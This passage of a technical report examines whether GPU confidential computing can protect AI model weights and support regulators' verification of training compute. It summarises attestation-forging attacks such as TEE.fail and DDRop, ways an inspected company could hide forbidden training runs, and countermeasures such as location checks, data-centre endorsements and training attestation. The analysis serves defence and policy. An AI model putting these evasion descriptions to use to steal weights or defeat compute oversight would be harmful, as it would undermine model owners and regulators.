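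**Direct trusted I/O** is the planned replacement for staging buffers on Blackwell. The GPU would first prove its identity and the state of its firmware, and the CVM would decide whether to accept it. The CPU and GPU would then encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, and the CPU would allow only the accepted GPU to reach the CVM's private pages.

Trusted I/O could remove many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. NVIDIA's programmers currently have to decide separately how to protect each queue, pointer and signal in shared memory, and they can easily miss one. Those structures could instead stay in private memory, and the link encryption would cover commands as well as data. An observer could still see when traffic flows. The CVM would also have to trust the GPU more, because staging buffers currently keep a faulty or compromised GPU out of the CVM's private memory.

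NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, is inconsistent about whether trusted I/O is available. It lists trusted I/O as an option for Blackwell systems with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers, but elsewhere describes it as a future feature. Later evidence supports the second description. Gu and colleagues noted that staging buffers were still in use with driver 590. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported the same for driver 595, as did Verma and Drean, who were still waiting for support from Linux and other software.

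Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the memory inside the GPU package. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it, but they could not get access to one in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid say in their introduction that weights are encrypted "in GPU memory", but their detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. Verma and Drean say the on-package memory is unencrypted.

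NVIDIA's release notes support Verma and Drean, because the notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. Unless NVIDIA documents otherwise, a model owner should assume that weights in a B200's memory are in plaintext, as they are in an H100's.

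## Can model owners and regulators rely on the GPU's attestation?

A model owner who rents an H100 server first puts the encrypted weights on it. Once the CVM and the GPU pass attestation, the owner's key server sends the decryption key. The owner can't undo this step, because whoever receives the key can decrypt the model.

An attacker who can fake the attestation doesn't need to attack GPU-CC. The key server sends the key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker decrypts the weights there. The weights never have to reach a GPU, so the session keys, the firewall and the PCIe encryption can't protect them. The owner loses the whole model, which is far worse than the metadata leaks that Gu and colleagues found.

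### Attacks that produce a false attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

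Researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could use any CPU, even one with no protection running, to sign a report describing any software.

A key server would also request the GPU's report. The researchers supplied a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and it passed. They then ran two applications, a notebook server and a chatbot front end, which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected. They didn't need to break NVIDIA's cryptography, because nothing tied the GPU in the report to the machine requesting the secrets. The fresh random number in the report request presumably doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forward it to the other computer.

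On AMD's recent Zen 5 server chips, they describe a narrower result. They recovered signing keys from an encryption library running inside a CVM.

None of these tests targeted a company's model weights. The nearest parallel is WireTap, a related attack on older Intel servers. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them its secret seed, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone at the blockchain company Ritual. A key server for model weights would likewise accept a forged attestation and release its keys.

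In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed *DDRop*, which made the physical part of such attacks quicker. The attacker needs $159 of parts and one brief visit to install the device, then does everything else in software, provided they control the host. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that TEE.fail had to slow down the server's memory, whereas DDRop runs at full speed and is harder to notice.

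On Intel TDX, the attacker can start a CVM containing a backdoor and have the CPU certify it as the trusted one. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also copy the memory of a customer's CVM, which keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. The second attack seems worse for a model owner, because every check may have been accurate when the owner made it. The CVM's memory holds the decrypted weights, at least briefly, and the master secret used to derive all the GPU's session keys. The published demonstrations are on CPUs, so extending them to the GPU's keys requires a small inference.

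Some attacks don't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. SEV-SNP is designed to keep out the hypervisor, so this attack is within its threat model. If AMD can fix a flaw like this with new firmware, key servers will also have to reject reports from the old version.

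An attacker who can redirect the connection may not need to forge an attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. In the attack, the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

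For a model owner, the diverted data could be the decryption key. CENSUS built a binding of this general type on Google Cloud by putting a certificate's hash in the CPU's signed report. That binding would be worth testing against the same attack.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks like TEE.fail to be outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing CPUs with an update, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware.

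NVIDIA's threat model covers interposers, but Intel's and AMD's do not. GPU-CC can't run without the CPU's protection, so customers get only the narrower coverage. An attacker who puts a cheap interposer on the server's memory can use it to reach the secrets that NVIDIA meant to protect.

In a large cloud, the exclusion is mostly reasonable. The Ritual post describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve a chain of people who know about it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a neutral third party because it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its customers than it could gain.

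That argument looks weaker for a frontier model's weights than for ordinary business data, since a government might bribe an insider or order the provider to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and compelled access as ways to get a device into a server. Guards also have less time to notice their attack. The model owner still gains protection against remote intruders and administrators who never enter the building, but the owner has to trust the cloud company with physical access. Reducing that trust was much of the reason to use confidential computing.

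An inspected party that holds its own chips controls the building, has as much time as it wants, and may be a government that can spend far more than $1,000. It could even open the GPU package. In their reply, the vendors effectively admit that they didn't design the attestation to withstand the most likely attacker in this use.

Many blockchain networks accepted machines from strangers, wherever those machines were, so their responses offer some evidence of how people handle this problem. According to the Ritual post, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had controls on who could join beyond requiring a valid attestation, or added them. There seems to be little reason for a regulator to rely on attestation alone when these networks do not.

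### What a regulator would need to know

Suppose a regulator forbids training jobs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and wants to know whether a cluster ran one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that rate, a job at the limit would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, or about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. They would fill 4,000 eight-GPU servers.

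GPU-CC is designed for a customer who distrusts the host. In an inspection, the customer and the host may be the same company, with the regulator as the outsider. That company controls what runs both inside and outside the CVM. It can also reset the GPUs with GPU-CC off, run a forbidden job in ordinary mode, and turn GPU-CC back on before the next inspection. A valid attestation report describes the GPU's current state, so it is little help in determining what the GPU ran earlier.

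The regulator's questions need different kinds of evidence:

| Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU with released firmware and confidential mode on? | GPU attestation |
| Which program ran, on what data, and which model did it produce? | CPU attestation of the CVM, plus trusted software inside it that measures the job |
| Where is the machine? | A signed statement from the data centre's operator, signal delays, or a visit |
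| How much computation has the cluster done? | Reliable logs from every chip over the whole period, or outside signs such as electricity use |
| Does the company have undeclared chips? | Sales and customs records, intelligence, or inspections |

GPU-CC contributes least to the last two. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't count operations, and confidential mode turns off the performance counters that might have helped. A chip that the regulator doesn't know about will never receive an attestation request.

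### Proposals for verification in hardware

Some proposals would add the missing functions to the chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the records account for the snapshots. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could amass a large untracked stock. The plan needs firmware that the inspected party can't replace. Signed firmware and attestation could help ensure this, but the plan doesn't depend on GPU-CC's encryption.

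*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes a separate processor that would check whether the AI chip's use complies with agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The design would require new hardware rather than use GPU-CC, and it is intended from the start to resist physical attacks.

Checks on a chip's location are closer to practical use. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without a copy of its signing key. The only part of GPU-CC that the method needs is the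 protected on-chip key that the H100 uses for attestation.

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, without prescribing a method. In December 2025, when US law did not yet require such checks, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location software. The software uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to offer it first on Blackwell, as an optional install. An honest company could use it to track its chips, but a smuggler would presumably not install it.

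### Checking the CPU and GPU together

TEE.fail exploited the gap between two separate reports, so an obvious remedy is to check them together. Intel (2026) says the joint service that CENSUS couldn't get working on Google Cloud now supports the H100 and the B200.

Checking the CVM's and GPU's reports in one workflow doesn't by itself prove that the CPU and GPU share a machine. Proving that requires something that binds the two, such as a record in the CVM's report of the keys it agreed with the GPU. This binding could stop an attacker who has only borrowed another computer's GPU report. It would do little against an attacker who also has a stolen Intel key, because they can forge the CVM's report, including the binding.

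### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares two ways of proving who runs the data center. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the cloud company signs a statement that it owns the machine with a particular identifier. The CPU includes the same identifier in its attestation, and the verifier checks that the two identifiers match.

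The other scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds evidence from a separate security chip on the server and can also check the hypervisor. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX machines at Google Cloud. They write that AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks some of the measurements the scheme needs.

For a model owner, this is probably the most useful remedy. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage would no longer be enough, because no cloud company would have endorsed that server. But at the time of the Ritual post, Microsoft's Azure vouched for its own confidential machines, while Google had no equivalent signature for ordinary CVMs using TDX or SEV-SNP, and Intel had not shipped the tools for its endorsement scheme. Both schemes also concern the CPU's machine, so the owner still needs a reliable way to tie the GPU to that machine.

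Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and it would keep passing attestation until its endorsement expired or the operator updated the inventory. If the inspected party runs the data centre, it would be vouching for itself, so a regulator would need someone else to sign the endorsements.

### Attesting what a training job did

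*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for verifying which model a job produced and from what data. Measuring software inside the CVM hashes the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished model. It puts the hashes into the CPU's signed report together with the GPU's attestation. A verifier with the right reference values can then confirm that a particular model came from particular data without seeing either.

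Training data is often too large for the CVM's memory. It stays on a disk that the host controls, and the training software reads records from it in random order. The CVM can hash each record as it arrives, but an ordinary running hash would come out differently for each order. The researchers therefore use a multiset hash, which multiplies together a number for each record:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^m(b)

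Here M is the collection of records, h(b) is the number computed from record b, and m(b) is how many times b occurs. The multiplication is done in a finite field, so the result stays a fixed size however many records there are. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. To catch a host that returns the wrong record, the software hashes each record together with the index it requested.

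The researchers tested this with Intel TDX and one H100. Training GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, took about 400 minutes. The measurements took 5.6% of the time with the data on disk and 0.014% with the data in memory. For fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, they took at most 2.3%. The overhead was much higher for attesting a single answer from a model, at up to two-thirds of the time, but it fell to between 4% and 11% over a session of 50 prompts.

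They also used a formal verification tool to show that the protocol meets its security goals under their threat model. That model excludes physical attacks, including swapping GPUs, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker like the one in TEE.fail. The researchers also assume that the AI model fits in one GPU's memory and leave proofs of distributed training to future work, so their results don't extend to a job on 32,000 GPUs.

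Even a version that worked at that scale would cover only the jobs a company chose to run through it, so it couldn't show that the company trained nothing else. It could still show that a declared model came from permitted data, which may be quite valuable to a customer or regulator.

### Inspecting the machines

If inspectors know that a site exists, they can visit it to count chips, compare the chips' identities with a declared list, and open a random sample of servers to look for interposers. If someone has altered a fraction f of the servers and the inspectors open n, their chance of finding at least one altered server is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of the servers altered, opening 300 gives them a 95% chance.

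Inspectors may also arrive too late. An attacker can install DDRop's device in minutes and can presumably remove it as quickly, so inspectors would need seals or cameras between visits. TEE.fail could leave even less to find, because once attackers have copied the key, they can remove the equipment and still sign false reports for any computer.

One stolen key may be enough to forge a report, even if it comes from outside the cluster under inspection. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from specific CPUs known to be in secure places. A regulator could keep a list of these CPUs, but it would have to be confident that nobody had tampered with a CPU before or after it was listed.
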